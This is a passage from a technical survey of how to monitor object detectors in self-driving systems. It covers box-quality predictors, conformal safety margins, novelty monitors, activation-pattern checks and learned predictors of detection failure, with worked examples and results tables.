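In *MetaDetect*, Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann (2020) train a second model to predict how well each box fits its object. For every box, they collect 46 measurements plus one probability per class. These include the box's score, its size, the number of overlapping boxes that non-maximum suppression removed, and how much those boxes varied. The model learns from annotated images to predict the box's IoU and whether it reaches 0.5, but at run time it needs only the measurements.

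The removed boxes are informative. With YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, and a score threshold of 0.5, MetaDetect distinguished correct boxes from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.964 on KITTI and 0.898 on COCO, compared with 0.918 and 0.806 for a model that used only the score. Adding measurements from ten dropout passes did not improve this further. Predicting the exact IoU was harder. At the same threshold on KITTI, MetaDetect explained 45% of the variation in IoU, compared with 40% using the score alone.

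These AUROCs are not directly comparable with the much lower 0.704 that Yatbaz and colleagues report for *TRIM*, because *TRIM* is meant to recognise frames with missed objects, while MetaDetect assesses boxes the detector has predicted. The AUROC also depends on the score threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the AUROC of the score alone on KITTI to 0.960, probably because it added many boxes that were easy to recognise as wrong.

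BayesOD and MetaDetect both depend on overlapping boxes, so they have far less to work with in detectors like YOLO26 that need no suppression.

### Changed weather, changed cities and computing time

The recent study *Query2Uncertainty* tests these methods on detectors that don't need suppression. Beemelmanns and colleagues used a six-camera detector and a lidar detector, both of the DETR type, which represents each possible object as a list of 256 numbers called a query. Their method learns which queries are typical of correct detections in the training data. When a query is unusual, the method changes how it corrects the score and the predicted box variances. This is closely related to the novelty scores that other monitors use to detect unfamiliar inputs.

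They fitted the corrections on 40% of the nuScenes validation data and tested them on the rest. They also tested them on simulated camera and lidar faults, including snow and changes in brightness. In a further test, they trained and calibrated the detector on scenes from Boston and ran it on scenes from Singapore. For the camera detector, the D-ECE was:

| Correction | Normal data | Simulated faults | Boston to Singapore |
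|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Isotonic regression for each class | 3.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| The same, adjusted for unusual queries | 3.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

Simple isotonic regression provides most of the improvement, provided it fits a separate curve for each class. With one curve for all classes, the error under simulated faults was 12.0%, almost as high as without correction. Even the best correction was less than half as accurate under the faults as on normal data, and the adjustment for unusual queries made a clear difference only in Singapore. Real snow may also affect sensors differently from simulated snow.

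The scores were much less accurate when the measure included box position. Even with the best correction in the table, the camera detector's LaECE was about 22% in all three tests. This is probably because the correction fits scores to whether a box counts as a match, and a matching box can still be well off centre.

Dropout and ensembles did poorly here too. Using six passes or six networks left the camera detector's D-ECE slightly above its uncorrected value, and the ensemble reduced mAP from 38.3 to 33.2. The researchers blame the grouping step, because nuScenes contains rows of traffic cones and barriers whose boxes are easy to merge by mistake. The gap was even larger for box positions. If a method gives a range that should contain the true position 90% of the time, one can check how often it does. Before any correction, the ensemble was off by an average of 28.9 percentage points across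 all such percentages, and the predicted variance by 4.4. Conformal prediction instead sets such ranges from the detector's past errors.

Judging how unusual the queries are takes little time. The more accurate of two versions took 9 milliseconds for 300 queries on an A100 data-centre processor, and the simpler one took 0.6 milliseconds with almost the same accuracy. A car's computer would probably take longer, but at ten frames a second it has 100 milliseconds per frame. Six full passes of the detector would be much harder to fit in that time.

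### When there is no box

Like the confidence score, all of these measures are computed for boxes the detector outputs, so a missed pedestrian has no entropy, variance or predicted IoU. Calibration measures don't count missed objects either, which *Correctness Metric Matters* lists among Kuzucu and colleagues' criticisms. For example, a detector that finds one pedestrian out of ten and gives that box a score of 1.0 has a D-ECE of zero.

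If the detector produced a box around the missed pedestrian but scored it just below the confidence threshold, a monitor may be able to recover the miss by keeping low-scoring boxes. Schubert and colleagues tested MetaDetect on boxes with scores as low as 0.01. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) describes MetaFusion, a pipeline that uses a second model to accept or reject boxes that the detector would otherwise discard on their score alone. The planner could treat the accepted boxes as ordinary detections, or a monitor could raise an alarm when several low-scoring boxes overlap in the vehicle's path. The number of false boxes grows quickly as the threshold falls, so the second model has to be very accurate to avoid constant alarms.

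Repeated passes can also reveal objects that the detector finds only some of the time. When Miller and colleagues set the entropy limit for the best F1 score, 42 dropout passes raised recall from 16.5% to 27.8%. The detector still missed 72% of the objects it had learned to recognise, and the number of unknown objects it mistook for known ones rose from 18,331 to 32,034, or about one per image.

An uncertainty map of the whole scene would cover places where the detector draws no box. Schubert and colleagues point out that segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, already provide a probability at each point, unlike detectors. A segmentation network running beside the detector could flag an uncertain patch of road where the detector reports nothing. It would need extra computing time, and it could miss the same pedestrian as the detector if both had learned from similar images.

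A map could instead use the detector's own probability that each anchor contains only background. But *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) finds that the steps after the network's raw output can leave background probabilities overconfident. Making them accurate on average would not help much. Suppose 20 of Faster R-CNN's 21,600 anchors lie on a missed pedestrian and the rest on background. A background probability of 99.9% everywhere would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the map would have the same value at the pedestrian as everywhere else.

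If the network gives the pedestrian's part of the image a high background probability in every pass, none of these replies works. A monitor can't rely on the confidence of the boxes elsewhere in the frame either, since the confidence baseline in the *TRIM* tests did worse than chance. To catch such a miss, a monitor needs other evidence, such as the detector's activations, earlier frames or a second sensor.

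## Safety margins from conformal prediction

An ensemble or a predicted variance gives a range for where each edge of an object might be, but the range can be far too narrow. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) tested such ranges on COCO with a target of containing the whole true box 90% of the time. The ranges from an ensemble of five Faster R-CNN detectors contained it 21% of the time, and those from a version of YOLOv3 that predicts its own variance contained it 8% of the time.

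Conformal prediction sets the range from errors the detector has already made on annotated images. In the same test, it reached 88% with Faster R-CNN, but its ranges were wider, averaging 55 pixels per edge compared with 12 for the ensemble. The basic method works with any detector, needs no retraining and adds almost no computing time.

### From past errors to a margin

Engineers start with a calibration set of annotated images that the detector wasn't trained on. They give each detected object a score for how far its box was off. If they want boxes that contain the whole object, the score for the left side is the number of pixels by which the object sticks out beyond the box's left edge. It is negative if the box has room to spare. They then choose an acceptable failure rate α, sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th one, where

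k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The kth smallest calibration score becomes the margin for every new box. With 99 calibration boxes and an α of 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 8 pixels, the vehicle moves the left edge of each new box 8 pixels outwards.

If the new object comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks among them. The margin is large enough if the new score is one of the 90 lowest, which has a probability of 90%. This guarantee holds however good the detector is, but a poor detector gets a larger margin.

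The size of the calibration set limits how small the failure rate α can be. A rate of 1% needs at least 99 boxes, and with exactly 99, the margin is the largest error among them. A rate of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 boxes.

### Covering all four sides

If the margin on each side fails for 10% of boxes, up to 40% of boxes could fail on at least one side. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by four. With 99 calibration boxes, k rises from 90 to 98, so each side's margin is its second-largest error instead of its tenth-largest.

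This is often more than necessary, because a box that is too small on one side is often too small on others as well. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) instead tried keeping only the largest of the four errors for each calibration box, taking the 90th smallest of these, and moving all four edges outward by that amount. A shared margin of 10 pixels enlarges a pedestrian's box from 60 by 120 pixels to 80 by 140, which is 56% more area.

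They compared the two methods on railway signals, using 3,414 frames from videos of 41 French railway lines and an α of 0.1. The table gives results for three detectors that had no extra training on railway images. Growth is the square root of the factor by which a box's area increases, so a box that becomes twice as wide and twice as tall has a growth of 2.

| Detector | Separate margins: growth | Separate margins: boxes covered | Shared margin: growth | Shared margin: boxes covered |
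|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 1.45 | 95% | 1.35 | 93% |
| DETR | 1.96 | 100% | 1.81 | 99% |
| DiffusionDet | 1.88 | 96% | 1.53 | 92% |

For DiffusionDet, the separate margins made a typical box about 3.5 times as large in area, and the shared margin about 2.3 times. Both covered more than the required 90%.

Using the same margin on every side makes a box larger than necessary if the detector's errors are mostly on one side. *TriCCOT* (2026), which presents an onboard detector for objects in space, computes a separate correction for each edge. A correction can be negative, so the method can shift a box as well as enlarge it. Mukama (2024), in *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions*, gets smaller regions by using copulas to model how the errors on different sides vary together.

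### Margins that suit the object

A fixed margin of 8 pixels on each side nearly doubles the width of a distant pedestrian's 20-pixel box but hardly changes a 200-pixel one. A margin set as a percentage of the box's size adds the most pixels to the largest boxes. De Grancey, Adam and colleagues (2022) applied conformal prediction to pedestrian detection in *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees*. According to Andéol and colleagues, De Grancey's team preferred fixed margins because percentage margins made the boxes of nearby pedestrians too large to be useful.

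On Berkeley Deep Drive, Timans and colleagues found that fixed margins met the 90% coverage target overall but fell well short of it for large objects. Scaling each margin by how much the predicted box varied across an ensemble of detectors made coverage more even. However, this made the margins slightly wider on average, and the vehicle has to run several detectors.

A predicted variance can be used to scale the margins in a single pass. The calibration score becomes the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the k-th smallest score is 2, a box with a standard deviation of 3 pixels gets a margin of 6 pixels, and one with a standard deviation of 10 pixels gets a margin of 20. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) tested this on three driving datasets in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*. IoU was up to 19% higher than with fixed margins, without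 losing coverage.

Scaling also makes the margin more useful for introspection. A fixed margin can't show which boxes are doubtful because it is the same for every box, but a monitor can raise an alarm when a scaled margin exceeds a set limit.

The right margin may also depend on the object's class, which the detector can get wrong. Timans and colleagues first build a set of classes that should include the true one 99% of the time, then use the largest margin of any class in the set. If the set contains "person" with a margin of 8 pixels and "bicycle" with 14, the box gets the 14-pixel margin. With a 90% target for the box, the combined guarantee is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. The method reached its targets on COCO and two driving datasets. The sets contained four classes or fewer on average.

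### What the guarantee assumes

The counting argument requires the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. Consecutive video frames break this condition. Suppose a calibration set has 990 boxes from ten parked cars, each shown in 99 frames. If the detector makes nearly the same error on a car every time, the set contains information about only ten cars. Andéol and colleagues left at least five seconds between detections when they extracted their railway frames, so that the same signal would not keep reappearing.

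Engineers could instead treat each drive as one example and score it by its largest error. The margin would then be large enough for every detected object in 90% of new drives. But this method needs many drives, because each one counts as only one example. With ten recorded drives, k is 10, so the largest error in any of them sets the margin.

Exchangeability also fails if engineers calibrate in one city and drive in another, or calibrate in summer and drive in snow. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews conformal methods for detection and finds that all the studies it covers assume exchangeable images. Ries and colleagues did test on data from a different domain. Their scaled margins were still tighter than fixed ones, but neither kind is guaranteed to reach its target there.

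A vehicle's own behaviour can cause a similar shift. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* describes a planner that uses conformal regions around the predicted paths of moving objects and demonstrates it at a simulated intersection full of pedestrians. The regions come from trajectories recorded in advance. If pedestrians react to the planner's driving in ways the recordings don't contain, the stated probability may no longer hold.

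Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is an average over scenes. Suppose 80% of objects appear by day and the margins cover 98% of them. Coverage at night could then be as low as 58%, and the overall rate would still be 90%. A single figure for all conditions can hide this gap, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that the only conformal method it found for adverse driving conditions reports coverage this way. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night, or for each class, but each group needs enough data of its own. Guaranteeing the rate for each individual image is impossible without further assumptions.

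The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 independent calibration boxes and a target of 90%, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across sets. With 999 boxes, this falls to about 1 point.

As with uncertainty estimates, the largest gap is that most of these guarantees apply only to objects the detector found. If a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians and the margins cover 90% of those, only 72 of the 100 are inside a box. Both Mukama and Timans et al. state this limit. In the railway tests, this limit made a weak detector look good. A version of YOLOv5m with extra training on railway images needed the smallest growth, 1.33, but it also output very few boxes.

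### Extending the guarantee to missed objects

Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a box contains its object with a loss between 0 and 1. The loss can be the share of an image's objects that the detector misses, so an image with two of four pedestrians missed has a loss of 0.5. Engineers then adjust a setting, such as the confidence threshold, only as far as they need to for

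(sum of losses on n calibration images + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new image. With 99 calibration images and an α of 0.1, engineers lower the confidence threshold until the losses add up to at most 9. The detector then misses, on average, no more than 10% of the objects in a new image. This guarantee still requires the data to be exchangeable.

Andéol and colleagues used risk control on the railway signals but kept the confidence threshold at 0.3 and only enlarged the boxes. For YOLOv5m and DETR without extra training, no margin could reach the 10% target because the detectors output no box to enlarge on too many images with signals. DiffusionDet could reach it with a growth of 3.2. When the loss was the share of each signal's area left uncovered, instead of the share of signals not fully covered, a growth of 1.6 was enough.

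The YOLOv5m with extra training had needed a growth factor of only 1.33 for detected signals but now needed 13, which makes the box around a 20-pixel signal 260 pixels wide. A missed signal also counts as covered if a neighbouring signal's enlarged box happens to include it, so the guarantee can hold even when the detector missed the signal.

Lowering the confidence threshold is a more direct way to recover missed objects. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) set this threshold first, then the box margins and class sets. They calibrated on 2,500 COCO images and tested on another 2,500. Their strictest rule required at least as many boxes as real objects in all but 2% of images, which meant keeping an average of 26 boxes per image from the DETR detector. A milder rule, which limited the average share of missing boxes to 2%, reduced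 the average number kept to 19.

With a 3% limit, DETR kept 24 boxes under the strict rule and YOLOv8 kept 15. But YOLOv8 then needed larger margins to cover 90% of objects completely. Its best growth was 3.9, compared with 1.3 for DETR.

Counting boxes doesn't check whether they are on the right objects. An image with three pedestrians meets the rule if the detector outputs three boxes around parked cars. The later steps therefore match each real object to its nearest box and calibrate the margins and class sets on those pairs. The results depend heavily on what "nearest" means. With a 5% failure rate each for location and class, the best DETR results were:

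| How objects are matched to boxes | Box growth | Classes in the set |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1.06 | 44 |
| By class | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| By a mix of both | 1.4 | 8.7 |

Matching by position gives tight boxes, but it leaves a set of 44 possible classes, which doesn't help predict how an object will move. The labels are nearly certain when matching by class, but the boxes are too large to steer around.

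None of these settings limits false boxes, and a vehicle whose planner braked for all 26 boxes would rarely move. Risk control needs a loss that never rises as the threshold is lowered, but the share of false boxes can rise or fall. Andéol and colleagues mention a different statistical method, used in medical imaging, that controls precision and recall together.

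## Unfamiliar inputs and how they differ from errors

The guarantees of conformal prediction hold only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images. A monitor can instead check for unfamiliar inputs directly and raise an alarm when one is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the detector learned from. Ferreira and colleagues note that much of the research on monitoring neural networks concerns such novelty alarms. These differ from error alarms because a detector can be right about an unfamiliar scene and wrong about a familiar one.

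### New objects and new conditions

An input can be unfamiliar because it contains a new kind of object. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road when the network has learned no class for dogs. An input can also show familiar objects under new conditions, such as fog, darkness or sensor noise, which researchers call covariate shift. Some inputs fall between these two cases because they show familiar kinds of object with unusual features, such as an overturned lorry, or pedestrians in winter clothes when all the training images date from summer.

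The remedy depends on the cause. Cleaning up the image or switching to a backup camera can help when the image is noisy, but a clearer image will not help a network recognize a dog if it has no class for dogs.

An image classifier has to give every image one of its classes, so it is always wrong about a new kind of object, but a detector can draw no box around it. If the detector ignores a dog and the annotators didn't label dogs either, the usual matching rules count the frame as correct, even if the car is about to hit the dog.

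There is no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a classifier's test images in three steps, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There is no obvious step at which the images become out-of-distribution.

### Novelty and error in one table

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
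|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Finds the car ahead in daylight | Misses a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car in daylight |
| Unfamiliar input | Finds every car in its first snowfall | Misses an overturned lorry across the lane |

A perfect novelty alarm flags everything in the bottom row and nothing in the top row. It catches the missed lorry but not the missed pedestrian, and it raises a false alarm in the snow.

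Suppose 500 of 10,000 frames are unfamiliar, and the detector is wrong on 30% of those and 5% of the rest. That makes 150 errors on unfamiliar frames and 475 on familiar ones. A perfect novelty alarm, which flags every unfamiliar frame and no others, would go off 500 times and catch 150 of the 625 errors, or 24%. The other 350 alarms would be on frames the detector got right.

### Distance from the training data

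A detector's confidence is a poor guide to novelty. In their tutorial on run-time monitoring, Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability above 0.95. Many novelty monitors therefore measure how far the network's activations for a new input are from its activations for the training images.

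The simplest check is whether each neuron's value lies within its usual range, but this ignores how neurons vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For two neurons with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r, it is

distance² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) ÷ (1 − r²)

If r is 0.9, the two values nearly always rise and fall together. An input with values of 2 and 2 has a distance of about 2.1. An input with values of 2 and −2 has a distance of 8.9, although −2 on its own is no more unusual than 2.

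This method usually assumes that the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, in which 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality as a more cautious basis, because it holds for any distribution. It guarantees only that at least 89% of values lie within that range, so a threshold expected to give 0.3% false alarms could give up to 11%.

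A Gaussian mixture represents each class with several overlapping distributions instead of one. GMM-Det, a monitor for detectors, rejects boxes that are improbable under every known class's mixture. Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance to the closest stored training examples without assuming a shape for the distribution, but the vehicle has to store and search those examples.

### Synthetic outliers and sensitive layers

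A detector could also learn to recognise unfamiliar objects from examples, but nobody can collect examples of everything it might encounter. *VOS* (2022) generates them during training. It models the activations of each class as a distribution and draws artificial outliers from the region where that distribution has low density. The detector learns to give these outliers high uncertainty. The method needs no image generator because the outliers are lists of activations rather than images, but engineers have to retrain the detector.

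*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) leaves the detector unchanged. It uses layers in which a shortcut connection carries the input past some convolutions and a normalisation step follows. The shortcut helps preserve differences between inputs. The normalisation uses averages from the training data, so unfamiliar inputs tend to produce abnormally high activations. ResNet-50, a common backbone, has four such layers.

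For each box the detector outputs, SAFE cuts out the matching region of all four feature maps and condenses these regions into one list of numbers. A small network then scores how unfamiliar the list is. The researchers trained this network to tell training images from altered copies. They made the copies by changing each pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the detector's error. The network never trains on new objects, so the method depends on new objects disturbing the activations in a similar way to the pixel changes.

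### Stored activation patterns and boxes

A monitor can also keep a record of how the network behaved on its training data. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record which neurons in a layer near the output have values above zero for each training image that the network classifies correctly. This gives each class a set of patterns of ones and zeros. At run time, the monitor compares the new pattern with the stored patterns of the predicted class and raises an alarm if none is within a chosen Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ.

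Suppose the monitor watches six neurons and has three stored patterns for "pedestrian":

| Stored pattern | Distance from 110010 | Distance from 001011 |
|---|---|---|
| 110100 | 2 | 6 |
| 110110 | 1 | 5 |
| 100110 | 2 | 4 |

With a limit of 1, the monitor accepts 110010 because it differs from the second pattern in one position. It flags 001011 because the closest pattern differs from it in four.

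The limit has a large effect. The researchers tested the monitor on handwritten digits, using a classifier that misclassified 1.19% of the images. The last column of the table follows from their figures.

| Distance limit | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

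A looser limit makes each alarm more likely to be right but misses most errors. These were ordinary test digits, so the monitor was catching errors on familiar kinds of input. In a test on traffic signs, a monitor for the stop sign with a limit of 3 flagged 4.6% of images, and the classifier had misclassified 55% of those.

Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a compact data structure that can handle only about 200 neurons. According to the later tutorial, another team stores the patterns as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on a graphics processor.

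In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record the range of each neuron's values instead of whether it is on. In a small example, five training inputs of one class give a pair of neurons the values (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The ranges for this class form a box, from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. When the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts it if the neurons' values are 0.02 and 0.35, but raises an alarm if they are 0.20 and 0.35.

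A single box can include large regions where no activations were recorded. For the two correlated neurons above, a box from −3 to 3 for each neuron would accept the unusual pair of 2 and −2. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide each class into clusters and give each cluster its own box. Their monitor checked four layers for 10,000 digits in about 2 seconds, while the stored-pattern method took 17 seconds for one layer. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also records activations from misclassified inputs, so the monitor can return "uncertain" as well as "accept" or "reject".

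Most of this work is on image classifiers. Schotschneider and colleagues list one box monitor for Faster R-CNN, by Wu and colleagues, which performed well on KITTI and Berkeley Deep Drive and required little computation.

### How researchers test novelty alarms on detectors

Wilson and colleagues use the benchmark introduced with VOS. The detector learns the classes of either PASCAL VOC (everyday photographs) or Berkeley Deep Drive. The unfamiliar images come from COCO and OpenImages, excluding any that contain those classes. The monitor must identify which boxes come from the unfamiliar images.

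The main score is the share of boxes from unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of boxes from familiar images. A lower share is better. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), which reprints the VOS paper, reports that VOS lowered this share by up to 9.36 percentage points compared with the best earlier method. On OpenImages, SAFE reduced it from 48.3% to 17.7%. The monitor therefore flags 82.3% of unfamiliar boxes instead of 51.7%, with false alarms on 5% of familiar ones.

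These scores probably overstate how well the monitors would work on the road. Berkeley Deep Drive consists of frames filmed from cars, while COCO contains kitchens, animals and sports. A monitor could score well by detecting that a picture wasn't taken from a car, which wouldn't help it detect a dog on the road. A fairer test would put unfamiliar objects into scenes from the same camera on the same streets.

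The benchmark also provides little information about errors. It labels each box by the image it came from, so the monitor is supposed to accept a false box on a familiar street. The monitor scores only boxes, so an unfamiliar object that the detector misses entirely doesn't affect the result.

Choosing unfamiliar data is also a problem for image classifiers. Cheng and colleagues criticise their own demonstration for using images of clothing as the only unfamiliar data for a digit classifier, and call for more principled data collection.

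### Should a safety monitor look for novelty at all?

Guérin and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs shouldn't be the goal of a safety monitor. The monitor's purpose is to stop wrong predictions, and novelty is a proxy for them. Researchers don't need this proxy because they can measure errors directly, by running the network on annotated images and checking which predictions are wrong. Error also has a clear definition for a given network and task, whereas researchers have to choose where to draw the boundary of the training distribution.

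To test how well detecting unfamiliar inputs stands in for detecting errors, they simulated a perfect novelty alarm. They paired each of three collections of small images (two of everyday objects and animals, one of house numbers) with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three contained images altered to fool the network. With two networks, this gave 54 tests. On new classes, the perfect alarm caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It did worse on the other two kinds, where many of its alarms were false because the network had classified the altered images correctly.

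The figure of 93% would be much lower in ordinary driving, because it depends on how common new classes are in the test. A classifier that is right on 93.7% of familiar images makes 630 errors on 10,000 of them. It gets every image of a new class wrong, so if the test also has 10,000 of those, a perfect novelty alarm catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If the test has only 100 images of new classes, the same alarm catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

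The choice of target also changed which of six real monitors looked best. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but had no clear lead when the researchers scored the monitors on novelty. Leaving misclassified training images out of the box monitor's record raised its average recall of errors from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at 68%. All these tests used image classifiers, but the argument also applies to detectors, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) follows it in judging monitors by the errors they reject.

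Novelty may still deserve an alarm because the detector's error rate on unfamiliar inputs is unknown. If engineers measured that rate only on summer roads, the detector may also be right in snow, but they have no evidence that it will be. A monitor that learned to predict errors from summer images is also untested in snow, so if it raises no alarm there, that is no longer good evidence that the detector is right.

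A recent experiment supports part of this reply. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, 2026) compares the two kinds of monitor on a small YOLOv5 detector that finds runways for landing aircraft. The novelty monitor measures four simple image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and flags values that were rare in training. The error monitor uses boxes in activation space. The paper tests both on 2,212 ordinary images and on corrupted copies. The table shows some of the results, converted into monitor recall and false alarm rate.

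| Test images | Images with an error | Novelty monitor: recall | Novelty monitor: false alarms | Error monitor: recall | Error monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Strong brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

On ordinary images, the error monitor was clearly better than the novelty monitor, which hardly improved on flagging images at random. Under strong noise, the error monitor failed almost completely. This may be partly because it checks only the boxes that the detector outputs, so it has nothing to check when the detector finds no runway.

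Under strong noise, the novelty monitor rejected every image, so it caught every error. In medium fog, it flagged a slightly larger share of the images the detector got right than of those it got wrong. Using the monitor this way amounts to not operating in such conditions at all. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such images are rare in practice. But a car may spend hours in fog, and the detector was still right on 74% of the foggy images. A less crude novelty monitor might do better.

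Dario and colleagues conclude that a system should use both a novelty monitor and an error monitor, with the novelty monitor first. They use "novelty monitor" only for monitors that examine the input alone, because unusual activations may come from a strange image or from the network misreading an ordinary one. By this definition, Mahalanobis distance, VOS, SAFE and the box methods are all error monitors, even if their inventors intended otherwise. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a narrower check of whether the activations contain the features that the network has been shown to rely on for its answer.

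The two monitors worked better together. Combined with a check that the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended limits, they caught 48% of the errors on ordinary images but also rejected 39% of the images the detector had got right. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too great for safety-critical systems.

The case for novelty alarms is also incomplete, because nobody can test an alarm on everything unfamiliar. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that engineers can measure an alarm's false alarm rate and compare it with other alarms on chosen datasets, but can't establish what share of unfamiliar inputs it will catch in use. Simple rules are easier to assess. The paper gives the example of a component meant only for Germany. If half of its uses outside the intended conditions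 happen abroad, and a location check recognises 99% of those, the check catches at least 49.5% of all such uses.

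## Learned predictors of detection failure

Most novelty monitors learn what familiar input looks like and flag whatever differs from it. Researchers can instead train a monitor on the detector's own mistakes. They freeze the detector's weights and run it on annotated images that it wasn't trained on. They then compare its boxes with the ground truth and label each frame as correct or as an error, using a labelling rule of their choice. A second model is trained to predict those labels from data that is also available on the road, such as the camera image, the detector's activations or its boxes.

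The images used to train the monitor have to be new to the detector, because a network makes fewer, and perhaps different, mistakes on images it was trained on. Setting these images aside uses up annotated data. For *LFA*, Keser and Knoll used 60% of KITTI's 7,481 annotated images to train the detector, 20% to train the monitor and 20% for testing, which left only about 1,500 images for training the monitor.

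### From whole images to activations

*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to systems that label every pixel of an image, estimate the camera's orientation or predict how memorable a picture is. The monitor used 14 general image features, such as colour and texture, and no data from the system it was monitoring, so it could reject an image before that system ran. Where a system had its own confidence score, that score often predicted failures better than the monitor did. Adding the two scores worked better than using either alone.

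Zhang and colleagues argue that a second model can recognise the first model's errors even if the first was trained well. Knowing that an answer is wrong often gives little information about the right one. For example, a monitor may correctly flag a frame with a missed pedestrian without giving the pedestrian's position. They add that the monitor can use properties of the whole image that are hard to build into the original system, and that ordinary training rewards correct labels rather than accurate confidence estimates.

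They also measured when a monitor is worth having. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost C points, and declining to answer scored 0. In six tests, the highest C at which the monitor still helped ranged from 0.67 to 9. Above that, declining to answer on every image scored better. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian should be far more than nine times the reward for one ordinary frame of driving, so a monitor for a car would have to be much more accurate than these were.

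In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) tested a monitor on a small drone flying through a forest. The drone estimated depth from a single camera, and a planner used the estimates to choose among 78 5-metre paths. The monitor learned to predict, from the images and the motion between them, what share of the paths the system would correctly judge as clear or blocked. A stereo camera on the same drone supplied the reference depth, so nobody had to annotate the 60,000 images. The monitor predicted failures better than the depth estimator's own variance did. With the monitor, the drone flew more than a kilometre on average before a pilot had to intervene, farther than without it.

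Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, applied the method to object detectors and used activations instead of the image. They computed the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each feature map in the last layer of Faster R-CNN's backbone. A map with the values 0, 0, 0 and 8 and a map with the value 2 everywhere both have a mean of 2, but their maximums are 8 and 2, and their standard deviations are about 3.5 and 0. With a ResNet-50 backbone, which has 2,048 maps in this layer, the summary has 6,144 numbers per frame and does not record where anything was in the image.

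A small network then learned to recognise frames whose mAP fell in the lowest part of the range. The table shows its AUROC with two backbones, and the performance of a baseline that counts the detector's boxes with a confidence above 0.5 and treats a low count as a warning.

| Trained on | Tested on | Pooled activations (ResNet-18 / ResNet-50) | Few confident boxes (ResNet-18 / ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
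| KITTI | KITTI | 0.902 / 0.846 | 0.872 / 0.890 |
| Berkeley Deep Drive | Berkeley Deep Drive | 0.820 / 0.795 | 0.632 / 0.637 |
| KITTI | Berkeley Deep Drive | 0.856 / 0.825 | 0.535 / 0.503 |
| Berkeley Deep Drive | KITTI | 0.696 / 0.587 | 0.619 / 0.553 |

Rahman and colleagues expected crowded scenes to be harder, so they treated a high count as the warning and got an AUROC of only 0.128 and 0.110 on KITTI. These values are so far below chance that the opposite rule, treating a low count as the warning, works well. The last column shows the results for this reversed rule, calculated as 1 minus their figures. On KITTI with ResNet-50, the reversed rule beats the trained monitor, but it does much worse on the more varied images of Berkeley Deep Drive.

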